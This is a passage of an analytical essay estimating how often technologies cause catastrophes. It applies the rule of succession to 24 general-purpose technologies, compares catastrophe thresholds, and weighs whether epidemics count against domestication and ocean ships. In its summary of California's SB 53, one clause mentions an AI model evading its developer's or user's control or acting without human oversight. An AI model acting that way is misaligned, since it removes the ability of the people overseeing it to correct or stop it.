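The n in the formula must count finished trials from a list fixed in advance. A reader of Cook's post asks about a proofreader who finds an error on the first page and none on the next 300. Treating those 300 pages as a clean series would be a mistake, because the proofreader would have picked the starting point after seeing where the error was. Another reader points out that 200 clean pages and 200 clean sentences both give a bound of 1.5%. Cook replies that the first is a rate per page and the second a rate per sentence. The 11.7% figure is a rate per technology, so it can't be compared directly with a risk per year or a risk by 2100.

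Applying the bound to AI also assumes that AI belongs with the technologies on the list. *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (Martin, Prim and colleagues, 2026) adapts an example of Popper's that shows how much this assumption matters. One theory holds that all swans are white, and another that all swans are black except in Raleigh, where they are white. Researchers who look only in Raleigh can't shift the odds between the two theories, however many white swans they count. In the same way, the theory that no general-purpose technology can cause extinction and the theory that only advanced AI can do so both predict 24 cases without extinction with certainty, so the record doesn't change the odds between them.

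### Misreadings in both directions

The 12% upper bound is high because the list of technologies is short, and it is not an estimate of the chance that a new technology will end humanity. Hanley and Lippman-Hand's main example shows the same effect. An old contrast agent, a substance that makes organs visible on X-rays, caused serious reactions in 15 of every 10,000 patients. Doctors then gave a new one to 167 patients and saw no reactions. The upper bound for the new agent is 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of the old one, but this is no sign that the new agent is more dangerous. The old agent would also have produced no reactions in 167 patients about 78% of the time. The bound is high because so few patients received the new agent.

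Using the upper bound as the expected rate can be harder to spot as a mistake when the bound goes into a further calculation. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a trial screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. The rule of three puts the upper bound on the false-alarm rate at 0.023%, from which Winkler and colleagues calculated a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder. Their best estimate of the false-alarm rate was lower and gave a 5.3% chance, so the supposedly cautious figure had made a serious illness look only a third as likely. With extinction, the mistake would usually exaggerate the danger, as it would if someone used 11.7% as the expected rate when weighing a technology's costs and benefits. Quigley and colleagues warn that combining several upper bounds compounds the pessimism.

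A record of 0 in 24 does not show that the risk is negligible, and "95% confidence" does not mean a 95% chance that the next technology will be safe. Iwasaki and Yoshida (2005), in *Statistical Inference for the Occurrence Probability of Rare Events*, put the rule of three in a form that discourages both misreadings: after no events among n patients, it would be quite possible to see three among the next n. Surgeons had been concluding from their own clean records that the risk was negligible. Eypasch and colleagues found upper bounds for fatal or limb-destroying injuries that ranged from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100. The highest bound corresponds to about 25 operations, almost the same amount of evidence as 24 technologies. Eypasch and colleagues called it "premature or even irresponsible" to declare an operation the method of choice from a single study of this kind.

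## Setting the threshold for what counts as a catastrophe

The upper bound of about 12% applies to extinction, and the simple formula behind it works only when the record contains no qualifying events. If the threshold is lowered, some events qualify, and at a low enough threshold nearly every technology on the list has caused a catastrophe.

### Thresholds in use

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the 2022 contest that produced the estimates of 3% and 0.38% for AI, had two thresholds. The higher was extinction, and the lower, as one of the organisers explains in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, was the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* that the median expert gave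 a 6% chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 and a 20% chance of a catastrophe that met the lower threshold. The median superforecaster gave 1% and 9%. The experts' estimate was therefore six times the superforecasters' for extinction, but only about twice theirs for the lower threshold.

Metaculus uses the same 10% definition and adds a category for near-extinction, the loss of at least 95% of humanity within 25 years. In *Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes*, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt (2023) counted past disasters using a lower threshold, the death of 1% of humanity in less than a decade. On the Future of Humanity Institute's website for their book on global catastrophic risks, Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković gave only rough limits. A disaster that killed 10,000 people or cost $10 billion would not qualify, and one that killed 10 million or cost $10 trillion would.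 They deliberately left the range in between vague.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on developers of the most powerful AI models, has by far the lowest threshold. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the enacted text, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. A California Assembly committee analysed an earlier version that set the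 casualty figure at 100 people.

| Threshold | Harm | Period | Deaths needed today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | everyone | often "by 2100" | 8.3 billion |
| Metaculus, near-extinction | 95% of humanity | 25 years | 7.9 billion |
| Tournament and Metaculus, catastrophe | 10% of humanity | 5 years | 830 million |
| Steinhardt | 1% of humanity | under 10 years | 83 million |
| Bostrom and Ćirković | 10 million deaths or $10 trillion | none given | 10 million |
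| SB 53 | over 50 killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion | one incident | 51, or none |

The tournament's threshold, the death of a tenth of humanity, is about 16 million times the law's. Each suits its purpose, since a legislature wants companies to report dangers long before anything kills that many people. People call events at either threshold catastrophes, but a base rate for one can't be used for the other.

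The time period can matter as much as the level of harm. The tournament's organisers left out climate change because experts thought its effects would come too slowly to kill 10% of humanity within five years. In a follow-up project, Karger's team brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI. The worried group put the risk by 2100 at 25%, 250 times the sceptics' estimate of 0.1%. When the team asked about the next 1,000 years and a wider set of outcomes, including a halving of the population with a large drop in wellbeing, the estimates were much closer, at 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics.

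### Numbers or shares, single events or running totals

A threshold can be a number of deaths or a share of the people alive at the time, and disasters rank differently under the two measures. In Steinhardt's data, World War II killed 70 million people, or 3.1% of humanity, while the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China killed 13 million, or 4.6%. The wars in which the state of Qin unified China just pass his 1% threshold with about 2 million deaths, while the Great Chinese Famine of 1959–1961 falls just short with about 29 million.

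A threshold set at a fixed number of deaths becomes easier to reach as the population grows. A million deaths was about 0.2% of humanity in 1520 and will be about 0.012% in 2029. Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters, faced this problem when estimating the chance that a natural pandemic would kill a million people within a decade. They counted four such pandemics in the past 100 years, which gives 1 − (1 − 4/100)^10, or 33.5%. As a second approach, they looked at the years in which an equivalent share of the population had died. Their own forecasts averaged 22%. The share killed is the better measure when the concern is extinction, because it shows how much of humanity survived, while the number killed is better when the concern is the amount of suffering.

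The other choice is whether to count single events or to add up a toll over time. Road crashes kill roughly a million people a year, the round figure Steinhardt uses in the notes to an earlier draft, *Base Rates for Catastrophe*. Added up over ten years, that is 10 million deaths, enough to meet Bostrom and Ćirković's standard, but a single crash rarely kills more than a few dozen people. Even the running total would take more than 80 years to reach 1% of today's world population.

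Whether many deaths count as one event is not always obvious. The Spanish flu killed 41 million people in about two years, and HIV/AIDS has killed 42 million in about four decades. Only the flu passes Steinhardt's test, partly because AIDS has killed more slowly and partly because the population had grown by the time it appeared.

When estimating extinction risk, it makes sense to separate road deaths from epidemics and wars. One crash hardly affects the chance of the next, so the yearly total changes little and cannot jump from a million to a billion. Infections cause more infections and attacks provoke more attacks, so deaths from epidemics and wars can grow very quickly. Running totals do matter for extinction when small harms build up in something everyone shares, as the damage from chlorofluorocarbons did in the ozone layer. They also matter for the separate question of whether a technology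 is worth having. SB 53 counts only single incidents, so a model that contributed to one death in each of a thousand unrelated incidents would not meet its definition.

### Steinhardt's count

To find out how often very large disasters happen, Steinhardt combined Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters, and forced labour, including slavery. He divided each death toll by the world population when the event began. He left out genocides because war death tolls often include them.

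He found 85 events that killed at least 0.1% of humanity: 33 wars, 28 famines, 15 epidemics, 6 cases of forced labour and 3 natural disasters. (The Taiping rebellion appears twice, as a war and as a famine.) Only 17 of the events were fast and killed at least 1%. The draft's table lists these as eight famines, five epidemics and four wars, but the text gives four epidemics and five wars. The Mongol conquests killed about 9% of humanity but don't count as fast because they took two centuries.

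Eleven of the 17 fast events have happened since 1500, or about 2% a year. For larger events, Steinhardt fitted a curve and found that, above the 1% level, the chance of an event that kills at least a share r of humanity is roughly proportional to 1/r, so events that kill at least ten times the share are about a tenth as likely. The rate at the 10% level is then 0.2% a year, or about 5% over 25 years. Steinhardt personally expected AI to add another 10 percentage points to that 5%.

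Steinhardt's 0.2% a year comes from the curve rather than a count, because no event since 1500 has killed 10% of humanity within a decade. Only two events on the whole list did, the Black Death and the Plague of Justinian. Two events in the roughly 2,250 years the list covers is a rate of about 0.09% a year, less than half of Steinhardt's figure. Counting only from 1500 gives zero events in about 520 years, so by the rule of three the rate could be as high as about 0.6% a year. The curve also fits recent centuries less well than it fits the whole list. If the 1/r pattern held exactly, about half of the 11 events since 1500 should have killed more than 2% of humanity. Only World War II and the Spanish flu did, and chance would produce two or fewer such events only about 3% of the time.

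Still, 0.2% a year is a reasonable rough figure. Over the 78 years from the tournament to 2100, it implies a 14% chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity, between the superforecasters' 9% and the experts' 20%. The comparison is inexact because the tournament required the deaths to occur within five years. The Plague of Justinian killed about 15% of humanity over eight years, so if the deaths were evenly spread, any five years of it would fall just short of 10%.

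The data are weakest for the distant past. The number of recorded catastrophes jumps in the 1500s and again in the 1900s in every category, including famines, which should have become rarer as farming improved. Steinhardt concludes that earlier chroniclers missed many events. He also warns that many of the death tolls are guesswork. An older table in his draft lists 18 million deaths for World War I, slightly under 1% of humanity, and 91 million for World War II. The later table lists 20 million and 70 million, and the 2 million added deaths move World War I across the threshold.

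It is also unclear whether the rate is changing. Two statistical tests found no sign that it varied between 1500 and 1900. The decades since about 1960 have been calm, and Steinhardt counts nine famines at the 0.1% level in the first half of the 20th century but only one in the second. He attributes the decline in famines to better production and storage of food, which may last, and the relative peace to American dominance, which could end. No event since 1945 meets the 1% threshold, but at a rate of 2% a year there would still be about a 20% chance of going 80 years without one.

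### Whether a technology caused any of them

Steinhardt writes that people have developed many technologies and "none has caused a catastrophe in the sense defined above". He infers that the arrival of a new technology cannot by itself raise the risk far above the historical rate.

This finding follows partly from how Steinhardt gathered the data. Wikipedia sorts disasters into wars, famines and epidemics, so a war counts as a war whatever weapons the armies had. Steinhardt considered technological disasters as a category but left them out because their tolls were much smaller.

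His claim is true under a strict attribution rule, which counts a disaster against a technology only when the technology fails or does harm in ordinary use, because no accident has killed close to 1% of humanity. The claim is false under a rule like the one in SB 53, which requires only that the technology materially contribute to the disaster. Railways took millions of soldiers to the front in World War I, and aircraft destroyed whole cities in World War II.

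A third rule counts a disaster against a technology only if the disaster would have stayed below the threshold without it. The An Lushan rebellion killed a larger share of humanity than either world war, without engines or factories. People evidently don't need modern technology to fight a war on that scale. The rebellion's armies did have iron, horses and crops for food, so this rule tends to count disasters against the ancient technologies on the list of 24 rather than the recent ones.

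Famines are even harder to classify. Steinhardt traces many of them to the climate or to bad government, and the Taiping rebellion to unrest that began with a famine. Farming can cause famine by leaving people dependent on a single harvest, but better farming is also a large part of why famines have become rare. A tally of catastrophes includes those that a technology helped cause but not those it prevented.

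Elsewhere in the same essay, Steinhardt makes a more careful claim, that technology "does not seem to be a direct culprit" in most human catastrophes. That claim is sound, but it is more reassuring about accidents than about what governments or terrorists might do with AI.

### The list of 24 at four thresholds

The table below applies two of these rules to the list of 24 technologies. It leaves out epidemics and nuclear fission, which need separate treatment. The lowest threshold uses SB 53's figures without its conditions about AI.

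| Threshold | Direct cause | Material contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0 | 0 |
| 10% of humanity within 5 years | 0 | 0 |
| 1% of humanity within 10 years | 0 | at least 8 |
| Over 50 killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | 19 | 22 |

The eight technologies in the third row did the most to supply and arm the world wars: iron, the factory system, the railway, the iron steamship, the internal combustion engine, the motor vehicle, the airplane and mass production. Another compiler could defend including a few more or a few fewer.

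At the lowest threshold, the events are industrial disasters and transport accidents. In 1984, a pesticide factory in Bhopal, India, leaked a toxic gas that killed thousands of people. In 1975, the Banqiao dam in China collapsed after a typhoon, and estimates of the death toll range from about 26,000 to 240,000. The list has no entry for chemicals or dams, so Bhopal has to go under the factory system and Banqiao under electricity, since the dam generated power as well as controlling floods.

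Ships, trains, buses and aircraft qualify easily. The computer qualifies because faulty flight software brought down two Boeing 737 MAX airliners and killed 346 people, and biotechnology because an anthrax leak from a Soviet military laboratory killed more than 60 in 1979. Even the wheel and the water wheel qualify. A broken wheel derailed a German express train in 1998 and killed 101 people, and a dam that supplied water mills in Massachusetts burst in 1874 and killed 139. The internet qualifies on property damage, because the NotPetya malware of 2017 cost about $10 billion. The five exceptions are writing, bronze, printing, lean production and nanotechnology. The total rises to 22 if bronze is held responsible for the battles fought with it, and writing and printing for the orders and propaganda behind wars.

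Under the strict rule, the observed rate thus ranges from 0% to 79% for the same technologies and history, depending on the threshold. It reaches 79% because a technology that billions of people use for decades has many chances to hurt 50 of them at once. At this threshold, the count mostly measures how widely people use a technology. About 80% would be a fair first guess for the probability that AI will ever be involved in an accident of this size. That figure provides almost no evidence about the risk of extinction, and it does not carry over to SB 53's own definition, because no earlier technology could evade its developer's control.

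The table also has a wide gap in the middle. Even by the highest estimate, the Banqiao collapse killed about 0.006% of humanity. Reaching 1% would have required roughly 170 times as many deaths.

### From small disasters to extinction

The record contains many small disasters and no extinctions, so one could estimate the rate of extinctions by measuring how quickly disasters become rarer as they get larger, then extending the curve. Insurers do this for losses larger than any on record. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (2026) fits 10,000 curves to resampled data on smaller cyber losses and extends them to events up to 1,000 times as large as the breach of the MOVEit file-transfer software, the largest event in the data. Multiplying the expected number of events per year by the share that the curve puts above a given size gives the yearly frequency of losses that large.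 Dividing one by that frequency gives the expected wait in years.

The curves are power laws, in which events ten times as large are rarer by a factor of 10^α. Steinhardt's 1/r pattern has an α of 1. When a power law is extended to extinction, the estimated rate is extremely sensitive to α. Suppose an accident that kills 240,000 people happens once a century. Extinction would kill about 35,000 times as many. If α is 2, the expected wait for extinction is about 120 billion years. If α is 1, it is 3.5 million years, and if α is 0.7, it is about 150,000 years.

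*Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) finds a tail exponent of about 0.7 for the financial losses from nuclear incidents between 1957 and 2011. With an exponent below 1, the average loss keeps rising as larger accidents occur and never settles at a stable value. The industry's own safety analyses, by engineers who knew their reactors well, had wrongly implied a much thinner tail, with an exponent above 2.

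More data on small events would not settle the shape of the curve for the largest ones. Chatterjee and Chakrabarti (2016), in *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters*, found that deaths in the largest wars and natural disasters follow power laws with similar exponents. But Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, reanalysed the tolls of historical epidemics and found that curves with much thinner tails could fit them equally well. In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (2012), the competing curves roughly agree over the range of the data but diverge beyond it, where there are no events to test them against. That study also found thinner tails for attacks with guns, knives and explosives than for attacks with unconventional weapons, so a curve for one technology may be wrong for another.

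Steinhardt's data show how much the choice of threshold can matter. Below the 1% level, events are rarer than the 1/r pattern predicts. Those that kill at least 0.1% of humanity occur at a rate of about 8% a year, while the pattern implies 20%. Steinhardt suggests that chroniclers may have missed many of the smaller events, in which case the pattern may still hold for the large ones. He also suggests that the true curve may be log-normal. It would then bend downward throughout, and the pattern would overstate the risk of the very largest events.

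Extending his pattern to 100% of humanity gives an extinction rate of 1 in 5,000 a year. That is far above the limit of 1 in 87,000 that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues put on the natural rate, so it can't have held for most of human history. Either the curve bends somewhere above 10% or the danger is much greater now than it used to be, and we can't tell which from the death tolls.

Steinhardt made a bolder extrapolation in draft notes but left it out of the published essay. It starts from causes such as malaria and cars, which each kill roughly a million people a year. Steinhardt guesses that AI has a 10% chance of killing at least 600 million people and a 5% chance of killing at least 6 billion, and arrives at about 2% for extinction. A tenfold increase in deaths that only halves the probability implies an exponent of about 0.3, a far heavier tail than the one for nuclear losses. Beard,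 Rowe and Fox (2020), who reviewed methods for quantifying existential hazards, complain that researchers often keep citing poorly made estimates when better ones exist.

Extending a curve from small disasters to large ones makes sense only if the same causes can produce both. A dam holds a limited amount of water and can drown only the people downstream, so no number of dam failures is evidence about extinction. Steinhardt argues that a disaster can become global only if it starts at that scale, as climate change does, or can spread through self-replication or people acting together. He thinks AI could spread in both ways, because it can copy itself and developers could train the copies to coordinate. If he is right, the death tolls of epidemics and wars are a better guide to AI's worst outcomes than those of industrial accidents like Bhopal and Banqiao, even though people more readily blame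 the accidents on technology.

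## Deciding whether epidemics count against farm animals and ocean ships

Epidemics have killed larger shares of humanity than any war, and two of the 24 technologies on the list, animal domestication and the three-masted sailing ship, may have contributed to them. People who kept animals caught infections from them, and European ships later carried infections to continents where no one had been exposed to them. The count at four thresholds excluded these deaths. Including them can put both technologies over the 10% threshold, which no technology in that count had crossed.

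### Three attribution rules

The three attribution rules used for wars and accidents can also be applied to epidemics. The strict one, here called the direct-cause rule, counts only harm that a technology causes through failure or ordinary use.

The but-for rule, familiar from negligence law, counts a disaster against a technology if the disaster would have stayed below the threshold without it. Applying the rule requires guessing what would have happened without the technology, including what people would have used instead.

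The contribution rule counts disasters that the technology made more likely or larger. It needs a minimum contribution, because almost any widely used technology slightly changes the odds of almost any later disaster. One way to set the minimum is by how much the technology multiplied the risk. A technology that multiplied the risk by R accounts for a share 1 − 1/R of the total, so one that raised the risk by a tenth accounts for 9%, and one that doubled it accounts for half. Nobody can measure R for the 16th century, but a rough guess is enough to exclude trivial contributions.

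### Diseases from farm animals

Measles has one of the best-documented links to livestock. Its closest relative was rinderpest, a now-eradicated cattle plague. In *Measles virus and rinderpest virus divergence dated to the sixth century BCE* (2020), Düx, Lequime and colleagues estimated when the two viruses separated. They recovered 96% of the measles virus's genome from a measles patient's lung, preserved in a Berlin museum since 1912, and compared it with 50 other genomes of measles, rinderpest and a related virus of sheep and goats. Mutations accumulate over time, so the differences between two genomes show roughly how long ago they had a common ancestor. Their estimate was 528 BC, with a 95% interval from 1174 BC to AD 165.

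Previous estimates put the split much later, such as the 11th or 12th century AD in *Origin of measles virus* (Furuse, Suzuki and Oshitani, 2010). One reason is that viruses seem to mutate quickly when researchers compare samples a few decades apart, but natural selection removes many of those mutations over the centuries. Applying the fast rate to the whole period makes the split look too recent. The sixth-century date has held up so far, and *Three paradoxical paradigms of measles virus* (Clark and Sinn, 2026) still uses it.

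The virus could have jumped to humans at any time between the split and about 1880, when the common ancestor of all known human strains was circulating. Most researchers accept that it went from cattle to people, but nobody has formally proved the direction. Measles dies out in populations below about 250,000 to 500,000 because it runs out of people to infect. The first cities of that size appeared around 300 BC, which is why Düx and colleagues favour an early jump. By 300 BC, people had been keeping animals for more than 7,000 years. If this account is right, cattle supplied the virus, but it could not become a permanent human disease until there were large cities.

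Ancient DNA provides evidence on a wider range of diseases. In *The spatiotemporal distribution of human pathogens in ancient Eurasia*, Sikora, Canteri and colleagues (2025) looked for microbes in DNA from the teeth and bones of 1,313 people who lived over a period of 37,000 years. They compared the DNA with reference genomes and checked the matches for the chemical damage typical of old DNA, which left 3,384 matches to species that cause disease in humans. Infections that people catch from animals appeared in the samples only from about 6,500 years ago and peaked about 5,000 years ago, when herders were migrating out of the Eurasian steppe.

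The timing fits the livestock account, but more than three-quarters of the samples came from western Eurasia, and the method could not detect RNA viruses such as measles and influenza. Sikora and colleagues also found plague in 42 people, and plague comes from wild rodents, not livestock. They suggest that epidemics may have emptied parts of Europe before the steppe herders settled there. That would be an early catastrophe linked to domestication, but the study can't show how many people died.

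For some diseases the link to livestock has weakened or disappeared. Tuberculosis used to be a standard example, but Tournier (2020), in *Pandemic Legion History More Complex than Previously Thought*, objected to a review that still listed it as a product of early farming, on the grounds that the bacterium was infecting people before farming began. The survey of ancient DNA can't be used to check this, since tuberculosis rarely leaves enough DNA in teeth and bones. Hepatitis B is also older than farming. According to *Ancient DNA insights into pathogens and their hosts*, researchers have recovered the virus from hunter-gatherers who lived around 10,000 BC. The origin of smallpox is still unclear, and its closest known relatives infect camels and African gerbils.

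### Deaths in the Americas after 1492

*Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying* (Koch, Brierley and colleagues, 2019) is the most thorough recent attempt to estimate how many people died after Europeans reached the Americas. No census exists from before the epidemics, so historians work backwards from tax records, army sizes, the remains of houses and the reports of early colonists, who had reasons to exaggerate. Koch and colleagues combined 119 published regional estimates to get a population of 60.5 million in 1492. They took the population in 1600 to be about 6 million, the median of five earlier estimates. The difference is 54.5 million, or 90% of the 1492 population.

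The world then had about 500 million people, so the loss was about 11% of humanity. In the World Economic Forum's *European colonisation of the Americas might have caused global cooling* (2019), written for a general audience, the researchers estimate 56 million deaths, or about 10% of humanity. They call it the largest loss of life in history relative to world population, but in Steinhardt's data the Plague of Justinian killed a larger share, about 15%.

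The event is less certain to reach the 10% line than these figures suggest. The middle half of Koch and colleagues' estimates runs from 39 million to 72 million deaths, or about 8% to 14% of humanity. Two older reconstructions that they discuss start with about 41 million people and imply losses of only 27 million and 31 million, or about 5% to 6% of humanity. Koch and colleagues also included every published estimate without judging its quality. Because they subtracted one population from another, their total includes some people who were never born, since birth rates fell as famine and social collapse followed the epidemics.

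Disease was the main killer, but Koch and colleagues also describe war, slavery and forced relocation, and famines that occurred because too few healthy people remained to work the fields. The share of deaths from each cause hardly matters for the ship, since both the diseases and the conquerors came by sea. It matters more for domestication, although the Spanish also brought horses.

On a small ship crossing the ocean, an infection could run out of people to infect before the voyage ended. *Transoceanic pathogen transfer in the age of sail and steam* models this process and finds that early voyages from Europe could plausibly have brought smallpox and, somewhat less easily, measles to the Americas. Influenza, which spreads and burns out faster, was unlikely to survive the trip. In *Reply to Uzoigwe*, Blackmore and Lloyd-Smith (2024) cite their estimate that the *Santa María*, Columbus's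 largest ship, would have had about a 25% chance of transferring smallpox or measles if it had left in 1492 with one infected person on board. Ten such ships would have had about a 94% chance of transferring the disease at least once. Smallpox was therefore very likely to arrive over decades of traffic, even though any one crossing would probably have failed to bring it.

### The grain ships of 1347

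Ships also brought the Black Death to Europe. The University of Cambridge's *Volcanic eruptions set off a chain of events* describes research by Martin Bauch and Ulf Büntgen, published in 2025, on why the disease arrived when it did. Tree rings from the Pyrenees indicate unusually cold, wet summers from 1345 to 1347, probably after one or more volcanic eruptions. Harvests failed around the Mediterranean. In 1347 Venice, Genoa and Pisa bought grain from the Mongols around the Sea of Azov, and the grain ships most likely carried fleas infected with plague. Milan and Rome apparently did not need imported grain, and most probably escaped the plague.

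*Palaeoecological data indicates land-use changes across Europe linked to spatial heterogeneity* gives a similar account and adds a political cause, an embargo that had blocked the Black Sea grain trade until 1347. In National Geographic's *Volcanoes may have helped spread the Black Death*, Hannah Barker, a historian not involved in the new research, says the epidemic would not have happened if any one of these factors had been missing.

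If Barker is right, the Black Death counts against ships, the grain trade, farming and a volcano under the but-for rule. The rule tests for necessary conditions, and a large disaster has many of them, so the test is less demanding than it first appears.

The Black Death doesn't count against either entry. The bacterium came from wild rodents in central Asia, not from farm animals. The grain ships that carried it sailed about a century before the three-masted type, and the list has no entry for older ships. If the compiler had written "sailing ships" instead of "three-masted sailing ship", they would have to consider counting the Black Death, which killed more than 10% of humanity within a decade, against that entry.

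### Applying the rules

Under the direct-cause rule, epidemics don't count against farm animals or ocean ships. Catching an infection from one's own cow might be a harm of ordinary cow-keeping, but people in the Americas mostly caught smallpox and measles from other people. The ships carried their passengers safely, and the harm came from the infections some passengers had.

The three-masted ship clearly counts under the but-for rule. It had no good substitute on the oceans until the iron steamship, so without it the epidemics of the 16th century would not have crossed the Atlantic on anything like the same scale. Even if steamships had later brought the same diseases, and faster, people could by then have had a vaccine against smallpox, one of the worst of them.

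Domestication is harder to judge under this rule. Koch and colleagues write that most of the diseases began in European farm animals. They list eight major ones: smallpox, influenza, measles, typhus, pneumonia, scarlet fever, malaria and yellow fever. Measles may well have come from livestock, but mosquitoes spread malaria and yellow fever, and lice spread typhus.

By a rough calculation, domestication passes the but-for test only if at least about half of the eight diseases came from livestock, which is possible but far from established. Koch and colleagues point out that new diseases often killed about 30% of a population with no previous exposure. If eight diseases each killed 30% of the people still alive, 0.7^8, or about 6%, would survive. If four of the diseases were removed, 0.7^4, or 24%, would survive, and the death toll would be 46 million, about 9% of humanity and just under the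 10% threshold. If only three were removed, the toll would be about 50 million and would still reach 10%. The real diseases were not equally deadly, so the result depends heavily on smallpox.

Under the contribution rule, epidemics count against both farm animals and ocean ships. Part of the evidence on farm animals comes from comparing the Americas with Eurasia. The peoples of the Americas had few domesticated animals, and few American diseases spread to Europe. We would expect this if livestock were a major source of epidemics, though Eurasia's larger cities and longer trade routes could explain some of the difference.

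| Entry | Direct cause | But-for | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal domestication | No | Only if about half the diseases came from livestock | Yes |
| Three-masted ship | No | Yes | Yes |

The same rules should apply to deaths in industrialised wars, but even World War II killed only about 3% of humanity (80 million people, according to the World Economic Forum article).

### From 0 in 24 to 2 in 24

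If farm animals and ocean ships both count at the 10% level, the record has two catastrophes in 24 technologies, an observed rate of 8.3%. Laplace's rule gives (2 + 1)/(24 + 2), or 11.5%, three times the 3.8% it gives for a record with no catastrophes.

The 95% interval runs from about 1% to 27%. With 24 technologies, there would be only a 2.5% chance of two or more catastrophes at the lower rate, and the same chance of two or fewer at the higher rate. The intervals in the table are all two-sided, so the upper limit for a record with no catastrophes is 14.2% rather than the one-sided 11.7%. The one-sided upper limit for two catastrophes is 24%.

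| Entries that count | Observed rate | Laplace's rule | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 3.8% | 0% to 14.2% |
| Three-masted ship only | 4.2% | 7.7% | 0.1% to 21.1% |
| Ship and animal domestication | 8.3% | 11.5% | 1.0% to 27.0% |
| Both, and plant domestication | 12.5% | 15.4% | 2.7% to 32.4% |

The last row is included because farm animals and ocean ships are not the only technologies the epidemics could count against. Crops fed the cities where measles could persist, and they fed most of the 60 million people in the Americas. Anyone who counts the deaths against cattle because cattle helped make them possible needs a reason for leaving out wheat and maize.

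A compiler who is unsure about an entry can average the rates with and without it, weighted by the chance that it belongs. For example, someone who is certain about the ship but gives domestication a 50% chance of belonging in the count would get 9.6%, halfway between 7.7% and 11.5%.

Farm animals and ocean ships, the 2 in the 2 in 24, also both count because of the same deaths, so the record counts one disaster twice. The formulas don't account for this. If each disaster can count only once, this one is better attributed to ships, and the record is 1 in 24.

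All of these are rates for the death of a tenth of humanity, and the extinction record is still 0 in 24.

### What a time limit does to the count

The counts of one, two and three depend on having no time limit. The forecasting tournament's threshold requires the deaths to occur within five years, but the deaths in the Americas were spread over about a century. To meet the threshold, about 50 million of the 60.5 million people living there would have had to die within five years.

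No single epidemic came close. In 1520 smallpox killed an estimated 30% to 50% of the people of Mexico. Many estimates put Mexico's population at around 20 million, so smallpox killed perhaps 6 to 10 million people, or 1% to 2% of humanity. In 1545–1548 an epidemic that the Aztecs called cocoliztli, whose cause researchers still dispute, killed about 80% of the remaining population, which was much smaller by then.

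A ten-year limit does not change the result. Smallpox reached the Inca territories in the late 1520s and reportedly killed 30% to 50% of the people there too. If those territories also had about 20 million people, the two epidemics together killed 12 to 20 million within a decade, or 2% to 4% of humanity. With either limit, farm animals and ocean ships no longer count at the 10% level, and the record returns to 0 in 24.

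At the lower threshold of 1% within ten years, the smallpox epidemics qualify. Adding farm animals and ocean ships raises the number of technologies that materially contributed to such a disaster from at least eight to at least ten.

### Slow, unintended and poorly understood harm

Arguably, the deaths in the Americas have little to do with the risk from a new technology today, whatever the rule or the time limit. Nobody on the ships knew what a virus was, whereas doctors can now identify a new infection quickly and often develop a vaccine. A disaster that takes a century also leaves time to respond, as governments did when they cut back chlorofluorocarbons. The circumstances were also exceptional, because the peoples of the Americas had been separate from those of Europe, Asia and Africa for 13,000 years, according to Koch and colleagues' article for the World Economic Forum. No population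 of comparable size is so isolated now.

People's ignorance at the time can also be a reason to count these epidemics. People fear new technologies largely because nobody yet understands everything they will do, and the people who used ocean ships could not have foreseen the ships' worst effect. Later generations usually understand a disaster better than the people who lived through it, so excluding every case that we would now handle better would make technologies look safe no matter how dangerous they were.

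Having time to respond did not help much either. In 1508, sixteen years after Columbus landed, a census found about 60,000 indigenous people on the island of Hispaniola. Most modern estimates for the whole Caribbean before contact are between 300,000 and 500,000. The Spanish could see that people were dying, even if they didn't know why, and they kept coming. Slow harm is easier to stop only if the people who control the technology want to stop it, and the Spanish were profiting from conquest while others died.

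Lack of intent is a poor reason to leave the epidemics out. Intent matters for blame, but a risk estimate has to include accidents and side effects. Many people who worry about AI expect harm that its developers never intended.

The isolation of the Americas is a better reason for caution about counting the epidemics, especially when estimating the risk of extinction. The diseases were so deadly there because people had never been exposed to them, while most of humanity lived on continents where many of them were already common. Even if everyone in the Americas had died, that would have been about 12% of humanity. The epidemics therefore provide almost no evidence that a technology could kill everyone, though they do show that a technology can devastate people who have no control over it.

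The record with a time limit is the closer match for the risk that AI will kill a tenth of humanity within a few years, and farm animals and ocean ships leave that record at 0 in 24. There is no good reason to impose a five-year limit on harm that builds up over decades, and for that kind of harm a count of one or two is easier to defend than zero.

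## Deciding whether nuclear fission belongs in the count

Nuclear fission, the splitting of heavy atoms such as uranium, powers both reactors and nuclear weapons. Its absence from the list of 24 is awkward for anyone comparing AI with earlier technologies, because it is the clearest past example of a technology that people knew could cause a global disaster. But adding fission because it is dangerous would mean choosing entries by their effects, so it has to pass the same tests as printing or the steam engine.

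### Reactors, weapons and the six characteristics

Ruttan (2006), in *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?*, names six general-purpose technologies that the American military helped to create: nuclear energy, mass production, aircraft, computers, the internet and the space industries. He considers nuclear power the clearest case of a technology that nobody would have developed without military money. The government built uranium enrichment plants for the wartime bomb project, the enriched uranium made a nuclear navy possible, and the navy's choice of submarine reactor led directly to the power reactor at Shippingport, Pennsylvania.

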